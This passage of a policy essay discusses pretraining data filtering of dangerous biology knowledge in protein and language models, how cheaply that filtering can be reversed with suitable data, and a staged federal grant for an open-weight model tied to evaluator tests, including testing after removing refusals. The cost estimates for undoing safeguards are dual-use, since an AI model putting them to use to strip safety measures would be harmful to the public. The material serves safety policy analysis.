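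Newer results are less encouraging about how long the protection lasts. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (October 2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues filtered viral proteins out of the training data for models that learn patterns in proteins, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. In the largest model, filtering cut the average score for ranking the effects of viral mutations by 0.12, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and barely changed scores for other proteins. One family of viruses accounted for most of the loss.

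Filtering took more away from larger models. Between the smallest and largest sizes, filtered models improved only 36% as much as unfiltered ones on viral mutations, but 99% as much on other mutations. Maiwald and her team note that Rathi and Radford (2026) and Roland and colleagues (2026) found the same trend in language models. But anyone with the right data could restore the lost ability, using at most about $80 of computing even for the largest protein model.

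Maiwald and colleagues also calculate that undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100, given a suitable dataset. So filtering can be ten times harder to undo than other safeguards and still be cheap to undo. If the cost rose in proportion to model size, it would be under $15,000 for a model with a trillion parameters. That might stop a careless or unskilled person, who would also have to find the data and know how to use it, but it wouldn't stop a government or a well-funded group.

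A related technique could suit the Manhattan trade better. The developer confines the dangerous knowledge to a small part of the model during training, then removes that part. One training run yields both versions, so a laboratory could keep the complete model for trusted users and publish the reduced one.

Both methods seem easier to apply to biology than to hacking. A model that lacks most details about dangerous viruses can still be useful to nearly everyone. But finding a software flaw to fix it takes much the same knowledge as finding one to exploit it, so a filter that removed this knowledge would probably ruin the model's ability to program. The White House's tests cover only cyber abilities, where filtering is likely to help least.

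A funder could reasonably require developers to filter biology content out of training data, since filtering costs little and an inspector can check it before training starts. But the funder shouldn't accept filtering as a substitute for testing the finished model.

### A conditional grant from application to release

Suppose a federal agency offers a start-up $300 million to train an open-weight model. It pays in instalments, each of which depends on a check:

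| Month | Check | Paid after passing | Public money already spent if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The application names an evaluator, danger thresholds and a data filter | $20 million | None |
| 3 | Inspectors confirm that the filter removed what the company promised | $80 million | $20 million |
| 7 | The evaluator tests a half-trained version | $50 million | $100 million |
| 10 | The evaluator tests the finished model after removing its refusals | $50 million | $150 million |
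| 12 | Two months as a monitored service pass without a serious incident | $100 million, when the weights come out | $200 million |

A failure in month 3 is easy to fix, because the company can filter its data again before it has used much computing. Month 7 is the last good time to change the training plan. If the half-trained model is already close to the limit in biology, the company can change the remaining training data or stop training.

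Suppose the model fails in month 10 because it can carry out a kind of attack that no downloadable model can. The agency withholds the remaining $150 million, and the weights stay private. It has spent the other $150 million without getting an open model, but the money isn't entirely wasted. The company can sell access to the model as a service and repay part of the grant from the income. The agency can give the test results to the people who defend the targets and publish the data filter for other developers.

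A model's failure on the safety test may also be temporary. If a Chinese laboratory publishes an equally capable model four months later, most of the marginal risk of releasing the American model disappears, and the evaluator could approve its release. By then the American model would have lost its lead, so the agency would have paid for a safe release that attracted fewer users.

The contract would have to forbid the start-up from releasing a model that fails the test. Otherwise, a start-up that had lost the remaining $150 million might release the model anyway to impress investors. Having to repay the grant would do little to deter a company about to go bankrupt, so the agency should be able to ask a court to block the release.

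Hedlin's version, in which the government pays only on delivery, would protect taxpayers better, because they would pay nothing after a failed test. But the prize would have to be larger to make up for the risk of failure. If the project costs the company $250 million and has a 20% chance of failing, a $300 million prize would bring in 0.8 × $300 million = $240 million on average, which is $10 million less than the project costs. The company would need a prize of at least $312.5 million to break even. The whole prize would also depend on the final test, instead of only the last $150 million, so the company would have more reason to hide a problem or fight a bad result. Payment on delivery is probably the better choice for a large company that can afford to fail, while instalments are safer for a start-up, provided that the agency is willing to stop paying.
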